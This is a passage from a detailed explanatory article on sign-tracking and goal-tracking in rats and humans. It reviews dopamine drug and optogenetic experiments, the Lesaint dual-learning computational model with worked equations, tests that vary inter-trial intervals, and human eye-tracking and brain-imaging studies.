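The timing of the effect matters more for the dispute. In the first experiment, sign-tracking faded gradually over the session, as the teaching-signal view would predict. But the rats had started the session only ten minutes after the injection, and the drug might have needed longer to work. Saunders and Robinson therefore trained 11 new sign-trackers and waited 35 minutes. This time the effect was strongest on the first trial, before the rats could have learned anything new about the lever. When the same rats later got the lever with no pellets and no drug, they began responding at full strength and slowed down only over the session. Even on the fourth day without pellets, they responded to the first few lever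 presentations about as much as before.

The drugged rats still remembered the lever. In video of eight sign-trackers, the rats turned toward it on more than 90 percent of trials with or without flupenthixol, but they were much less likely to walk over to it on the drug. Effort did not explain the drop, because approach fell even when the scorers counted a touch that did not move the lever as an approach.

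Saunders and Robinson conclude that each time a cue appears, dopamine in the accumbens core converts what a rat already knows about the cue into attraction. The first-trial result is hard to explain if dopamine is only a teaching signal. It is compatible with a teaching signal that also affects how strongly a stored value drives behavior, and the model with two learning systems reproduces the injection results in simulation. The result provides little evidence about dopamine's role in learning, since these rats had finished learning before they got the drug.

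### A click instead of a lever

Flagel and colleagues' drug experiment compared two rat lines whose dopamine systems already differed, so the same dose might have affected them differently. Roughley and Killcross (2019), in *Differential involvement of dopamine receptor subtypes*, avoided this problem by using rats from a single population and varying the cue. Some rats got a lever, which produces sign-tracking, and others got a click, which produces goal-tracking. During training, the rats received drugs that block one or both of the two main types of dopamine receptor, D1 and D2.

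In this experiment, rats needed working D1 receptors to learn either response, while D2 receptors mattered specifically for sign-tracking. Dopamine still played a different part in the two behaviors, but the goal-trackers needed it too. Flagel and colleagues' goal-trackers, by contrast, had learned while on a drug that blocks both types of receptor.

The conflict may come from the kind of cue used. Saunders and Robinson discuss two earlier studies that used sounds as cues, in which blocking dopamine throughout the body or shutting down the accumbens reduced visits to the food cup. They note that both sign-trackers and goal-trackers seem to want a tone. A rat that runs to the cup when it hears a click may therefore be responding to a cue it wants, while a goal-tracker that runs to the cup when a lever appears may be acting on what it expects. The two behaviors look identical but may depend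 on dopamine to different degrees.

The claim that goal-tracking does not need dopamine is therefore too broad. The evidence better supports the claim that rats disposed to goal-track can learn what a lever predicts, and go to the cup, while a drug is blocking their dopamine receptors. Whether a rat goes to the lever or the cup is an imperfect guide to which kind of learning is responsible.

### Switching dopamine neurons off and on

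Optogenetics lets researchers test whether dopamine matters when the lever appears or when the food arrives, which they can't do with a drug that lasts for a whole session. They give selected neurons a light-sensitive protein, then use light in the brain to silence or excite those neurons for a few seconds at a time.

In *Inhibition of Dopamine Neurons Prevents Incentive Value Encoding of a Reward Cue*, the researchers silenced dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area, the part of the midbrain that supplies the accumbens, while the lever cue was present. This prevented sign-tracking but did not affect goal-tracking, and the same rats developed sign-tracking once the silencing stopped. Video showed that untreated rats also spent more time near the lever's location when the lever was absent, so it attracted them even between presentations. About 84 percent of rats of this strain tend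 to sign-track, so the strain is poorly suited to testing effects on committed goal-trackers. The experiment also can't separate the effect of silencing on what the rats learned about the lever from its effect on how attractive they found the lever at that moment.

Ethan Herring and colleagues in Sara Morrison's laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh silenced dopamine neurons in male and female rats when the reward pellet arrived, after the eight-second cue. The rats were slower to take up sign-tracking, but goal-tracking developed as usual. A few days after the silencing ended, some of the affected rats became sign-trackers. The results appeared in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in June 2025, and Neuroscience News' *How Dopamine Shapes Risky Reward Behaviors* includes the paper's abstract and Morrison's account of it.

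This is the clearest evidence so far about learning. The dopamine neurons could still respond while the lever was extended, so a lack of dopamine at that moment cannot explain why the rats ignored it. Something that normally happens when the food arrives must make the lever more attractive on later trials, as in the prediction-error account.

The opposite manipulation, exciting the dopamine neurons at the time of the reward, did not make rats learn to sign-track any faster. When the extra stimulation stopped, their progress stalled for a few days. Morrison compared this to giving the rats a bigger reward and then taking half of it away, and suggested that the brain scales its response to the rewards available.

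The simple update rule can explain why learning stalled but not why it didn't speed up, because a bigger reward should produce a bigger error and faster learning. Scaling could explain both. Suppose that stimulation doubles the dopamine response to a pellet and the brain soon treats the doubled response as 1. Learning then proceeds at its normal speed. If the stimulation stops when the lever's value is 0.5, an ordinary pellet counts as only 0.5. The error is then zero, so the lever's value stops rising until the scale readjusts. These numbers are invented, and the experiment did not test this mechanism, but the example shows that the result can be consistent with learning from prediction errors.

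Neurons in the accumbens take part in both behaviors. In earlier work from the same laboratory, Gillis and Morrison (2019), in *Sign Tracking and Goal Tracking Are Characterized by Distinct Patterns*, recorded from accumbens neurons in eight rats over seven days of training. On the last day, 58 of 122 neurons fired more when the cue appeared, and many fired more strongly before faster responses, whether the rat went to the lever or the cup. Activity at the reward fell over training only in the sign-trackers, which matches the dopamine recordings. The evidence linking firing to response speed is weaker for the lever than for the cup, partly because only three sign-trackers, with 15 of the 58 neurons, contributed to it. Still, the results suggest that two kinds of learning influence the accumbens and that only one shows signs of a shrinking prediction error there.

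Other brain chemicals also shift the balance between the two behaviors. Datta and colleagues report that scopolamine, which blocks one class of acetylcholine receptor, reduced sign-tracking and increased goal-tracking. A drug that interferes with the supply of acetylcholine shifted goal-trackers toward the lever. Some other chemicals probably work through dopamine, since blocking cannabinoid receptors in the ventral tegmental area reduced both lever contacts and the accumbens dopamine response to the cue. An animal may therefore need dopamine to sign-track without dopamine being the reason it is a sign-tracker.

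### Prediction error, motivation or performance

Neuroscientists still disagree about what dopamine signals, and the newest studies support different parts of the rat evidence. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* supports prediction error. In its experiment, mice smelled an odor and then, instead of water, received light stimulation of the dopamine fibers in their accumbens. In five mice, dopamine began to rise at the odor, dip when expected stimulation didn't come, and respond less to stimulation that the mouse expected. Control mice, which lacked the light-sensitive protein, showed none of these changes.

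*Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026) describes how the circuit might do the arithmetic. When the researchers stimulated a type of accumbens neuron that connects to the dopamine neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and then fell quiet, even in untrained mice. The delayed quiet in effect subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now, which is close to the difference $V_{\text{next}} - V_{\text{now}}$ in the formula.

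If the circuit computes prediction errors before an animal has learned anything, the sign-trackers' dopamine is expected, but the goal-trackers' needs explaining. Their circuit might be computing errors normally while the lever does not retain any value. This is roughly the rival reading. Naoshige Uchida, who led the mouse work and is a leading proponent of the prediction-error account, accepts part of Flagel and colleagues' conclusion. He told Mesa that not all reward learning depends on dopamine and that other mechanisms also support it. Vijay Namboodiri, whose competing theory is that dopamine signals whether a meaningful event was caused by a recent one, said that the new findings do not rule his theory out.

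Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues (2025) reject the prediction-error account. They found that changing dopamine activity in mice altered how much force the animals exerted and when they switched behaviors, but not what they learned. They argue that dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area adjust the strength of motivated behavior as it happens. Their account fits the sign-trackers that stopped approaching the lever on the first trial after an injection, but not the rats that still failed to sign-track in session 8, after the drug was gone. Nor does it fit the rats that learned more slowly when Morrison's laboratory silenced dopamine only when food was delivered.

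An account in which dopamine contributes to both learning and performance explains sign-tracking best. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) propose that brief dopamine bursts directly drive the learned response as well as teaching the animal about the cue. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) instead gives learning priority over performance. The injection results are hard to reconcile with that priority, at least in the accumbens core, although a drug that blocks receptors for a whole session is a cruder intervention than any natural change in dopamine.

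Evidence about visits to the food cup is a greater problem for the 2011 reading. *Dopamine supports reward prediction to constrain reward seeking* (2025) found that cues that made food very likely and imminent produced a large dopamine response in rats' accumbens core, and the rats checked the food cup. Cues that made food less likely produced less dopamine and more exploratory searching. When the researchers suppressed the dopamine response to the cue, rats checked the cup less and searched more. The experiment did not compare sign-trackers with goal-trackers, and searching for food is not the same as gnawing a lever. But goal-trackers respond to cues by going to the cup, and dopamine promoted that behavior here. Goal-trackers could still learn about a lever without dopamine, but a trip to the food cup can't be treated as evidence that dopamine was not involved.

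## A model with two learning systems and a test of it

The food cup stays in the chamber all day and is empty most of the time, whereas the lever comes out only when food is about to arrive. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* (Lesaint, Sigaud and colleagues, 2014) presents a computer model based on this difference. The model is meant to explain why the same training produces two behaviors and why dopamine in goal-trackers keeps responding to food they expect. Flagel and Robinson, who ran much of the rat work, co-wrote the paper.

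Each simulated rat has two learning systems that run at the same time. One works out the quickest way to the food, and the other stores a value for each object in the chamber. The rats differ mainly in how much weight they give each system when choosing what to do.

### A trial as a series of choices

The model divides a trial into a few states, each defined by what is present and where the rat is. In each state the rat picks an action, which leads to the next state. Computer scientists call this a Markov decision process. The same action in the same state always has the same result, so only the rat's choices involve chance.

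The important choice comes when the lever appears. The rat can go to the cup and put its head in, so that it is there when the pellet drops. It can also gnaw the lever until the lever withdraws, or explore the rest of the chamber, but then it has to walk to the cup before it can eat. It gets the same pellet in every case, but going straight to the cup saves a step.

The model hardly accounts for time. The rat chooses once per trial where to spend the eight seconds that the lever is present, so it can't try the cup and then move to the lever.

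### The quickest way to the food

The model-based system learns what leads to what. It stores $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a)$, the reward that follows immediately from the action. Both start at zero. After each step, the stored probability of the transition that occurred moves toward 1 by a fraction $\alpha$, the learning rate, and the stored reward moves toward the actual reward by the same fraction. From these the system computes how much reward each action promises:

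$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\max_{b} Q(s',b)$$

Here $b$ stands for the actions available in the next state, and the formula assumes that the rat will choose the best of them. The discount factor, $\gamma$, lies between 0 and 1 and makes a reward worth less for every step the rat has to wait.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.8 and the rat has learned the task. Eating the pellet is worth 1. Waiting at the cup, one step earlier, is worth 0.8, and going to the cup when the lever appears is worth 0.64. Going to the lever adds a step, so it is worth 0.512. The system then compares each action with the best one available, which gives the action's "advantage":

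$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \max_{b} Q(s,b)$$

The advantage is 0 for the cup and 0.512 − 0.64 = −0.128 for the lever, so a rat with only this system would usually go to the cup.

### A value for each object

The other system is model-free, but it stores its values in an unusual way. An ordinary model-free learner stores a value for each state, or for each action in each state. This one stores a value for each object the rat can turn to, such as the lever or the cup, and uses it wherever and whenever the rat meets that object. Lesaint and colleagues call the objects "features". At each step, the system updates only the object that the rat's action is directed at:

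$$V(o) \leftarrow V(o) + \alpha\,\delta \qquad\qquad \delta = r + \gamma V(o') - V(o)$$

$V(o)$ is the value of that object, $r$ is the reward the rat gets at that step, and $V(o')$ is the value of the best object it could turn to next. The prediction error is $\delta$, and in the model it corresponds to the brief dopamine responses that Flagel and colleagues recorded.

The lever's value rises when the rat is gnawing it as the food drops. If food is worth 1, the error at that moment is 0.8 − V(lever). The value falls slightly at the previous step, when the rat walks up to the lever and the lever is still the best thing to turn to next. That error is 0.8 × V(lever) − V(lever), or −0.2 × V(lever). The gain and the loss cancel when the lever is worth about 0.67, so its value settles there.

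The cup gains value in much the same way when the rat waits at it, but the cup is also there between trials. Rats visit it then and find nothing. Lesaint and colleagues do not simulate those visits one by one. Instead, they lower the cup's value by a fixed proportion $u$ before each new trial:

$$V(\text{cup}) \leftarrow (1-u)\,V(\text{cup})$$

A higher $u$ represents more disappointing visits. In *Impacts of inter-trial interval duration on a computational model*, Cinotti, Marchand and colleagues (2019) used a learning rate of 0.03 and set $u$ to 0.1 or 0.01. For a rat that always waits at the cup, gains and losses balance at a cup value of roughly 0.2 when $u$ is 0.1, and between 0.5 and 0.6 when $u$ is 0.01. The lever loses no value between trials because the rat never encounters it then.

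The model explains the dopamine recordings by where each animal goes during the cue. A sign-tracker goes to the lever, whose value rises until the food is hardly a surprise, so the prediction error moves from the food to the lever's appearance. A goal-tracker goes to the cup. Each pellet raises the cup's value and each interval between trials lowers it again, so the cup never becomes worth as much as the food, and the pellet still produces a prediction error after many sessions.

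### One choice from two systems

When the simulated rat has to act, the model adds up the two systems' outputs:

$$P(s,a) = (1-\omega)\,A(s,a) + \omega\,V(o)$$

$P$ is the action's combined score, and $o$ is the object the action is directed at. The weighting parameter, $\omega$, runs from 0, where only the model-based system counts, to 1, where only the object values count. A standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

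$$p(a) = \frac{e^{P(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{P(s,b)/\tau}}$$

Here $p(a)$ is the chance that the rat picks action $a$, and the sum runs over all the actions it could take. When the temperature, $\tau$, is high, the rat picks almost at random, and when it is low, the rat nearly always picks the action with the highest score.

The following example leaves out exploration and compares only the lever and the cup, with a temperature of 0.15. The lever is worth 0.67 as an object.

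| ω | Value of the cup | Score for the lever | Score for the cup | Chance of choosing the lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.2 | −0.088 | 0.010 | 34% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.271 | 0.100 | 76% |
| 0.05 | 0.6 | −0.088 | 0.030 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 45% |

In the second row, the lever's score is 0.5 × (−0.128) + 0.5 × 0.67, or 0.271, and the cup's is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.1. Dividing the difference of 0.171 by the temperature gives 1.14. With two options, softmax gives the lever a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.14), or about 76 percent.

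The two rats in the top half of the table have the same knowledge and object values and differ only in ω. In the bottom half, the cup keeps more of its value between trials. The rat with an ω of 0.5 now slightly favors the cup, while the other rat hardly changes. The ω above which a rat prefers the lever rises from about 0.21 with a cup value of 0.2 to about 0.65 with a cup value of 0.6.

These values of ω are close to the ones that fit real rats. Lesaint and colleagues matched the simulated rats' choices to an earlier set of behavioral data using a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and varies the best candidates over many rounds. *Modelling animal conditioning with factored representations in dual-learning systems* (Lesaint, 2014), a doctoral thesis that reprints the paper, gives the fitted values as 0.499 for sign-trackers, 0.276 for intermediates and 0.048 for goal-trackers.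 Even a sign-tracker has learned the quickest way to the food and gives about half the weight to its model of the task, but the lever's pull is stronger.

The fit also gave each group its own values for the model's other settings, and some look odd. The learning rate was 0.031 for sign-trackers and 0.895 for goal-trackers, although real rats acquire the two behaviors at a similar pace. To check that ω accounted for the differences between groups, the researchers refitted the model with all other settings shared across groups. The ω values of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.05 still produced the three kinds of behavior and the two dopamine patterns, though the fit was less close.

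### Why "model-free" is not enough

Lesaint and colleagues also tried combining the model-based system with an ordinary model-free learner, but no settings made the simulated rats sign-track. This is why a common summary of the work, that sign-trackers are model-free and goal-trackers are model-based, is incomplete.

The reason is that the two systems arrive at the same values. An ordinary model-free learner learns by trial and error that going to the cup when the lever appears is worth 0.64 and going to the lever is worth 0.512. Its advantage for the lever is therefore −0.128, the same as the model-based system's, so any weighted average of the two is also −0.128. In the example above, every rat would choose the lever about 30 percent of the time, whatever its ω.

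The model produces sign-tracking because it assigns values to objects. The rat goes to the lever because the lever has a higher value as an object than the cup, even though that is a slower way to reach the food.

The researchers also tested three other combinations. Two of them used an idea from earlier work by Peter Dayan and colleagues, in which approaching a cue earns a bonus equal to the value of the current situation.

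| Systems combined | Lever and cup behavior | Dopamine recordings | Learning on flupenthixol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-based and object values | Reproduced | Reproduced | Reproduced |
| Ordinary model-free and object values | Reproduced | Reproduced | Failed |
| Ordinary model-free, with a bonus for the lever | Reproduced | Failed | Failed |
| Ordinary model-free, with bonuses for lever and cup | Reproduced | Failed | Failed |
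| Model-based and ordinary model-free | Failed | Not pursued | Not pursued |

Four of the five combinations reproduce the behavior, so the behavior alone is weak evidence for any of them. The dopamine recordings rule out the two models with bonuses. In those models, the prediction errors come from an ordinary model-free learner, which treats the cup between trials and the cup during a trial as parts of different states. When a simulated rat finds the cup empty between trials, the cup's value during a trial does not fall, so the error when food arrives fades in all the simulated rats, including the goal-trackers.

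The flupenthixol experiment rules out the combination of ordinary model-free learning with object values. Both systems learn from prediction errors, so a drug that blocks dopamine should stop goal-trackers from learning too, but real goal-trackers still learned.

### How well the model handles the drug experiments

To simulate flupenthixol given to the whole body, Lesaint and colleagues shrank every prediction error in the object system and raised the temperature. The simulated rats then chose almost at random for seven sessions. When the drug was gone, the goal-trackers went to the cup, because their model-based system had kept learning during those sessions. The sign-trackers did not approach the lever, because they had learned almost nothing about its value.

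This result depends partly on the assumption that the model-based system's learning does not need dopamine. That system updates its stored reward by the difference between the reward it gets and the reward it expected, which is also a kind of prediction error, but the simulation leaves this update intact. The simulation shows that the rest of the results follow from that assumption.

In the model, the drugged sign-trackers did not turn to the cup instead because they gave too little weight to what they had learned about the way to the food. This explanation also depends on the other settings. The fitted sign-trackers had a discount factor of 0.996, so the extra step to the lever hardly reduced the value of the food, and their model-based system barely preferred the cup. With the discount factor of 0.8 from the worked example, a sign-tracker whose objects had gained no value would choose the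 cup about 60 percent of the time. Lesaint and colleagues reported simulations with shared settings for the behavior and the dopamine recordings, but not for this experiment, so it is not clear that a difference in ω alone would reproduce its results.

The model has more trouble reproducing the effects of the injections that Saunders and Robinson made into the accumbens core after training. It reproduces the overall drop in sign-tracking, but only after the simulated rats have had time to relearn the lever's value, whereas real rats showed the drop on the first trial. The simulated rats also went to the cup more often when they stopped going to the lever, because the softmax rule always selects an action. Real sign-trackers mostly stopped going to the lever without going to the cup instead.

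Lesaint and colleagues acknowledge both failures. They tried scaling the errors down instead of subtracting from them, because this could have produced an immediate effect. But in the other experiment, scaling only slowed the learning of sign-tracking, which the drug should have stopped.

### Changing the time between trials

The model explains old data with a fair number of adjustable settings, so new predictions test it better. The most important prediction concerns the inter-trial interval, the time between trials. When the interval is shorter, a rat has fewer chances to find the cup empty, so the cup should keep more of its value. More rats should then go to the cup, and the dopamine response to the pellet should shrink. A longer interval should have the opposite effects.

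The behavioral part of this prediction was fairly likely to hold, because several earlier studies had found that sign-tracking develops less well when trials are close together. The dopamine part was new. Lesaint's thesis also proposes a more drastic change, removing the cup between trials. In simulation, this turned rats with sign-trackers' settings into goal-trackers or intermediates and left goal-trackers unchanged.

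Lee, Gentry and colleagues (2018) tested the prediction about intervals in *Manipulating the revision of reward value during the intertrial interval*. They trained 19 hungry male rats for ten days, with 25 trials a day and the lever presented for the usual eight seconds. Seven rats had 60 seconds between trials and twelve had 120 seconds. Electrodes in the accumbens core recorded dopamine throughout. The scores below use Meyer and colleagues' index, where +1 is pure sign-tracking and −1 is pure goal-tracking.

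| | 60 seconds | 120 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time in the cup during each interval | 6.8 seconds | 15.1 seconds |
| Average score, first five sessions | −0.38 | 0.10 |
| Average score, last five sessions | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| Dopamine response to the pellet, all sessions | No different from baseline | Above baseline |

Rats with the longer interval sign-tracked more and had larger dopamine responses to both the lever and the pellet. Within each group, dopamine at the pellet was also higher in sessions when the rats had spent more time in the empty cup. This correlation was weak, with time in the cup accounting for 12 percent of the variation in one group and 8 percent in the other. But it is useful evidence because every rat in a group had the same interval, so the interval alone cannot have produced it.

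The results support the model, but less firmly than Lee and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the results validate it. The two groups' behavior differed most early on, and by the last five sessions the average score was above zero in both, so the short interval may have delayed sign-tracking more than it prevented it.

The dopamine results are also weaker than they first appear. Most of the tests treated each session as a separate data point, although sessions from the same rat are not independent. When the researchers averaged within rats first, the differences between groups in the responses to the lever and the pellet were barely significant in a one-sided test and would not have reached the usual threshold in a two-sided one. They also report that the pellet response in the 60-second group fell significantly with training, which would be the classic prediction-error pattern.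 But the statistic they give (t = 1.14, with 59 degrees of freedom) is too small to be significant, so there may be a misprint.

Changing the interval changes other things besides visits to the cup. A longer wait makes rewards rarer, and animals generally learn an association faster when the gap between rewards is long compared with the cue. Lee and colleagues discuss whether this affected the results, and whether longer delays and uncertainty about the reward played a part. They argue that both groups seemed to learn at similar speeds, because rats in the 60-second group were already visiting the cup during the cue in the first sessions. They suggest changing how often rats enter the cup while keeping the interval the same. Covering the cup between trials would do that and would come close to the test in Lesaint's thesis.

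### Simulating the new experiment

Cinotti and colleagues then ran the model on the new experiment. Their test was not independent, because the two teams overlap and Mehdi Khamassi is an author of the original model paper and both later ones. But they were quite candid, and reported several mismatches between the model and the data.

Cinotti and colleagues simulated 20 rats with a range of ω values, mostly high, and put each one through both conditions. As predicted, the simulated rats came to favor the cup with short intervals and the lever with long ones. But the effect was far larger than in real rats. On a scale from −1 to +1, the simulated rats' preference for the lever over the cup shifted by more than 1.2 between conditions, while the average scores of Lee and colleagues' two groups differed by roughly 0.3. The measures are not identical, but one likely reason for the gap is the choice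 of $u$. Cinotti and colleagues picked its two values by hand to illustrate the effect, and one is ten times the other, whereas the real rats with the longer interval spent only about twice as long in the empty cup.

The model had to be changed to account for the response to the pellet. In the original version, a rat that has been at the lever when the food arrives compares the food with the lever's value, so how often it found the cup empty should not affect its response. But in sessions of pure sign-tracking, Lee and colleagues had found larger responses to the pellet after long intervals. In sessions of pure goal-tracking, where the original model predicts this effect, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Both comparisons included only a few rats.

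Cinotti and colleagues changed the rule so that a rat attends to the cup when it eats. The error at that point is 1 − V(cup) for every rat, and it is larger after long intervals, as in the recordings. But if sign-trackers and goal-trackers both compare the pellet with a cup of low value, both should keep responding to the pellet. The model then explains less neatly why the response faded in Flagel and colleagues' sign-trackers and persisted in their goal-trackers.

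Another surprise turned out to fit the model without any repair. Lee and colleagues had thought that the larger dopamine response to the lever after long intervals went beyond the model's predictions. But the error when the lever appears is the difference between the best object now available and the chamber as it was a moment before:

$$\delta = \gamma \max\big(V(\text{lever}),\, V(\text{cup})\big) - V(\text{chamber})$$

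In Cinotti and colleagues' version, the chamber's value also falls between trials, so the lever's appearance is a bigger improvement after a long interval.

The simulations also show that the experiment tested the model's object system. Simulated rats with an ω of 1, which use only object values, switched between lever and cup when the interval changed, while those with an ω of 0 hardly reacted. Cinotti and colleagues conclude that the effect of the interval is not hard evidence for a combination of two systems, because the object system alone produces it. The main evidence for a model-based system is still the older finding that goal-trackers learn while on flupenthixol.

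The model also predicts that short enough intervals would turn a whole mixed population into goal-trackers, including animals with a high ω, which Cinotti and colleagues call "latent" sign-trackers. Long intervals would never turn the whole population into sign-trackers, because animals with a low ω would keep going to the cup. If that is right, a rat's behavior under one schedule may not show what kind of learner it is.

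### To the cup first, then to the lever

The model and the data differ most clearly in what the rats did within a trial. In the later sessions, rats with 60 seconds between trials went to the cup when the lever appeared, stayed about two seconds, and then moved to the lever. Over the last four seconds of the cue they were sign-tracking, with an average score of 0.24. Rats with 120 seconds between trials went to the lever soon after it appeared and kept pressing it.

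The original model cannot produce this because it allows only one choice per trial. Allowing more choices does not help. When Cinotti and colleagues added a second decision halfway through the cue, the simulated rats went to the cup more often in the second half than in the first, as an animal that partly plans its way to the food would, because it benefits from being at the cup when the pellet drops. The real rats did the opposite and left the cup as the time of food delivery approached.

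Cinotti and colleagues suggest that uncertainty might explain it. In their simulations with short intervals, the lever's value rose slowly over the sessions even though the simulated rats seldom chose it. Real rats might go first to the cup, which has the higher value, and then to the lever because they are still unsure of its value. Nothing in the model makes rats seek out what they are unsure about, so this explanation would need a different model. A simpler possibility is that going to the cup for two seconds and then gnawing the lever is not goal-tracking in the usual sense, and that the short interval mostly changed where the rats looked first.

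In the model, the lever's value rises gradually, so goal-tracking should become less common with enough training, even with short intervals. Some studies have found that goal-tracking is unstable in this way, although the groups in Meyer and colleagues' longer training stayed distinct.

### Other ways to build two behaviors

*A Systems-Neuroscience Model of Phasic Dopamine* (Mollick, Hazy and colleagues, 2020) describes another model that produces both behaviors. It is called PVLV, for "primary value, learned value", and follows the brain's anatomy more closely than the Lesaint model does. Its learned-value system, based in the amygdala, learns about cues and drives the dopamine burst when a cue appears. Its primary-value system, based in the ventral striatum (which includes the accumbens), learns when to expect the reward and cancels the burst that the reward would otherwise cause.

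Unlike a simple prediction-error model, PVLV lets the dopamine bursts at the cue and at the reward change separately, and there is good evidence that they can. Mollick and colleagues cite studies in which the reward came more than about four seconds after the cue. Dopamine neurons learned to respond to the cue, but their response to the reward hardly faded even after long training. The lever in the usual experiment is out for eight seconds, so a lasting response to the pellet may be less strange than it seemed in 2011, and the sign-trackers' fading response may be the one that needs explaining.

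Mollick and colleagues link sign-tracking to the learned-value system and goal-tracking to the primary-value system. This link is hard to reconcile with Saunders and Robinson's accumbens injections, which mainly reduced visits to the lever. Lesaint and colleagues place the object values that drive sign-tracking in the accumbens core, which fits those injections better. But PVLV covers a much wider range of findings, including how animals learn about unpleasant events and learn that a cue no longer predicts anything.

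Kaveri and Nakahara (2014), in *Dual Reward Prediction Components Yield Pavlovian Sign- and Goal-Tracking*, simulate both behaviors without a model-based system. Their simulated animal uses prediction errors to learn a single reward prediction, which is the sum of two parts, one tied to the cue and the other to the memory of the reward that the cue calls up. The animal goes to the cue if the first part is larger and to the food if the second is. This model is simpler, but if dopamine carries the prediction error, blocking dopamine should stop both parts from developing, yet goal-trackers still learned on flupenthixol. Lee and colleagues add that no rival computational model of the two behaviors had predicted the effect of the interval.

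### A weight fixed in advance

In the Lesaint model, the researchers set each simulated rat's ω before training, and training does not change it. A rat with an ω of 0.05 becomes a goal-tracker because of that setting. The model shows that a single difference between learners could be enough to produce different behavior and dopamine responses with the same lever and pellets, but it does not explain why one learner would have a higher ω than another.

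The model also leaves little room for chance to create the difference between sign-trackers and goal-trackers. Because the object system updates only the value of what the rat is attending to, a simulated rat that starts with the cup at first learns nothing about the lever's value. But softmax makes it try the lever occasionally, so it eventually learns that value too. Lesaint's thesis notes that a simulated rat's starting values have no long-run effect on its behavior, because learning overwrites them. In machine learning terms, a different random seed changes the early sessions more than the outcome, and learning in the model is not strongly path dependent.

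In real rats, ω might vary with experience, as Lesaint and colleagues mention. Models of instrumental learning commonly shift control from the model-based to the model-free system as training goes on, and Cinotti and colleagues suggest building such a shift into this model. Lesaint and colleagues only guess at what ω corresponds to in the brain. They suggest that the connections from the two systems to the regions that select actions differ in strength between sign-trackers and goal-trackers.

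## Gaze and brain signals in people, and rats tested on a second task

If ω describes a lasting trait of the learner, it should matter outside the lever experiment. People who rely more on model-free learning should differ from others in brain activity as well as behavior, and rats that sign-track should also favor model-free learning when making choices. Researchers have tested both predictions, and the results partly support them.

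Adults are harder to test than rats, perhaps because they have learned not to touch things that don't belong to them, so most human studies measure where people look. *Implementations of sign- and goal-tracking behavior in humans* (Heck, Durieux and colleagues, 2024) found 48 studies of sign-tracking or something close to it. Of these, a 2020 experiment by a team in Berlin and Dresden tests the two-system account most thoroughly.

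### Five cues and five coins

The team tested 18-year-old men in a brain scanner, and 129 of them provided usable eye-tracking data. Each of the 80 trials began with a tone and an abstract picture on one side of the screen. Three seconds later the picture disappeared, and after another three seconds a picture of a coin appeared on the other side. The coin meant a win of 1 or 2 euros, a loss of 1 or 2 euros, or nothing. Each of the five cues always led to the same coin, and the researchers told the men to memorize the pairs.

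Here the cue stands in for the lever, and the place where the coin will appear stands in for the food cup. The researchers measured gaze during the last second the cue was shown, because people's first glances mostly go to whatever has just appeared. They took the share of time a man spent looking at the cue and subtracted the share he spent looking at the coin's location, then calculated how this score changed with the amount of money at stake.

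Suppose a man spends 80 percent of that second looking at the cue for winning 2 euros and 10 percent looking at the coin's place, which gives a score of 0.70. With the cue for losing 2 euros, the shares are 60 and 20 percent, and the score is 0.40. His score rises by 0.30 over 4 euros, so his slope is 0.075 per euro. The researchers called the 43 men with the highest slopes sign-trackers and the 43 with the lowest slopes goal-trackers. The average slope was 0.059 in the first group and −0.036 in the second.

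Both groups learned the pairs. When the men later had to choose the better of two cues, goal-trackers were right 97.8 percent of the time and sign-trackers 95.2 percent, a difference that was not significant.

### Surprise about value and surprise about events

A model-based learner can learn from another kind of prediction error, the state prediction error. It measures how unexpected an event is, regardless of its value, so an unexpected loss produces the same error as an equally unexpected win. Before training, each of the five coins has a 0.2 chance of following a given cue. When one of them appears, the state prediction error is 1 − 0.2, or 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.15, which the team used for the brain data, the expected chance of that coin rises to 0.32, so the error is 0.68 if the same coin follows that cue again.

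The researchers expected model-free learners to look at a cue according to its learned value, and model-based learners to look at it for as long as they were unsure what would follow. Uncertainty explained gaze better than value did in the goal-trackers, but neither explanation was clearly better in the sign-trackers.

The team then combined the two explanations with a weighting parameter, which averaged 0.48 in sign-trackers and 0.84 in goal-trackers. A weight of 1 means that only model-based uncertainty counts, and 0 means that only model-free value counts, which is the reverse of the Lesaint model's scale. On the Lesaint scale, the human weights would be 0.52 and 0.16, not far from the 0.50 and 0.05 that fitted the rats. But the resemblance doesn't mean much, because the rat weight balances two kinds of value, while the human weight balances value against uncertainty.

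The other measures mostly pointed the same way:

| Measure | Sign-trackers | Goal-trackers |
|---|---|---|
| Pupil size just before the coin | Came to be larger when they expected a win | Shrank as the pairs became familiar |
| Button presses with a cue in the background | Depended more on the cue's value | Depended less on the cue's value |
| Reward prediction error in the accumbens | Detected | Not detected |
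| State prediction error in the parietal cortex | Detected | Detected, and stronger |

For the button test, the men first learned to collect certain shells on the screen by pressing a button repeatedly. The researchers then filled the background with cues from the other task. The cues had nothing to do with the shells, but sign-trackers pressed more when the background cue stood for a win and less when it stood for a loss. This resembles a behavioral sign of incentive salience in rats, which is that a cue can prompt an animal to seek a reward. The group difference was modest, and the researchers used a one-sided test.

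The brain results came from 39 men in each group. The scanner tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. In sign-trackers, activity in the accumbens rose and fell with the reward prediction errors that a simple learning model calculated for each trial. The researchers found no such pattern in goal-trackers. Signals of state prediction errors were clear in both groups, so sign-trackers were also learning which coin followed which cue.

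### What a split into thirds can support

Like the early ranking of rats by thirds, this split would have produced equal groups even if the slopes had been mostly noise. The slopes were spread broadly around zero. But noise alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the groups, because they also differed in pupil size, button presses and brain activity, which the researchers had not used to form them. The weights of 0.48 and 0.84 are weaker evidence because they come from the same gaze data as the groups.

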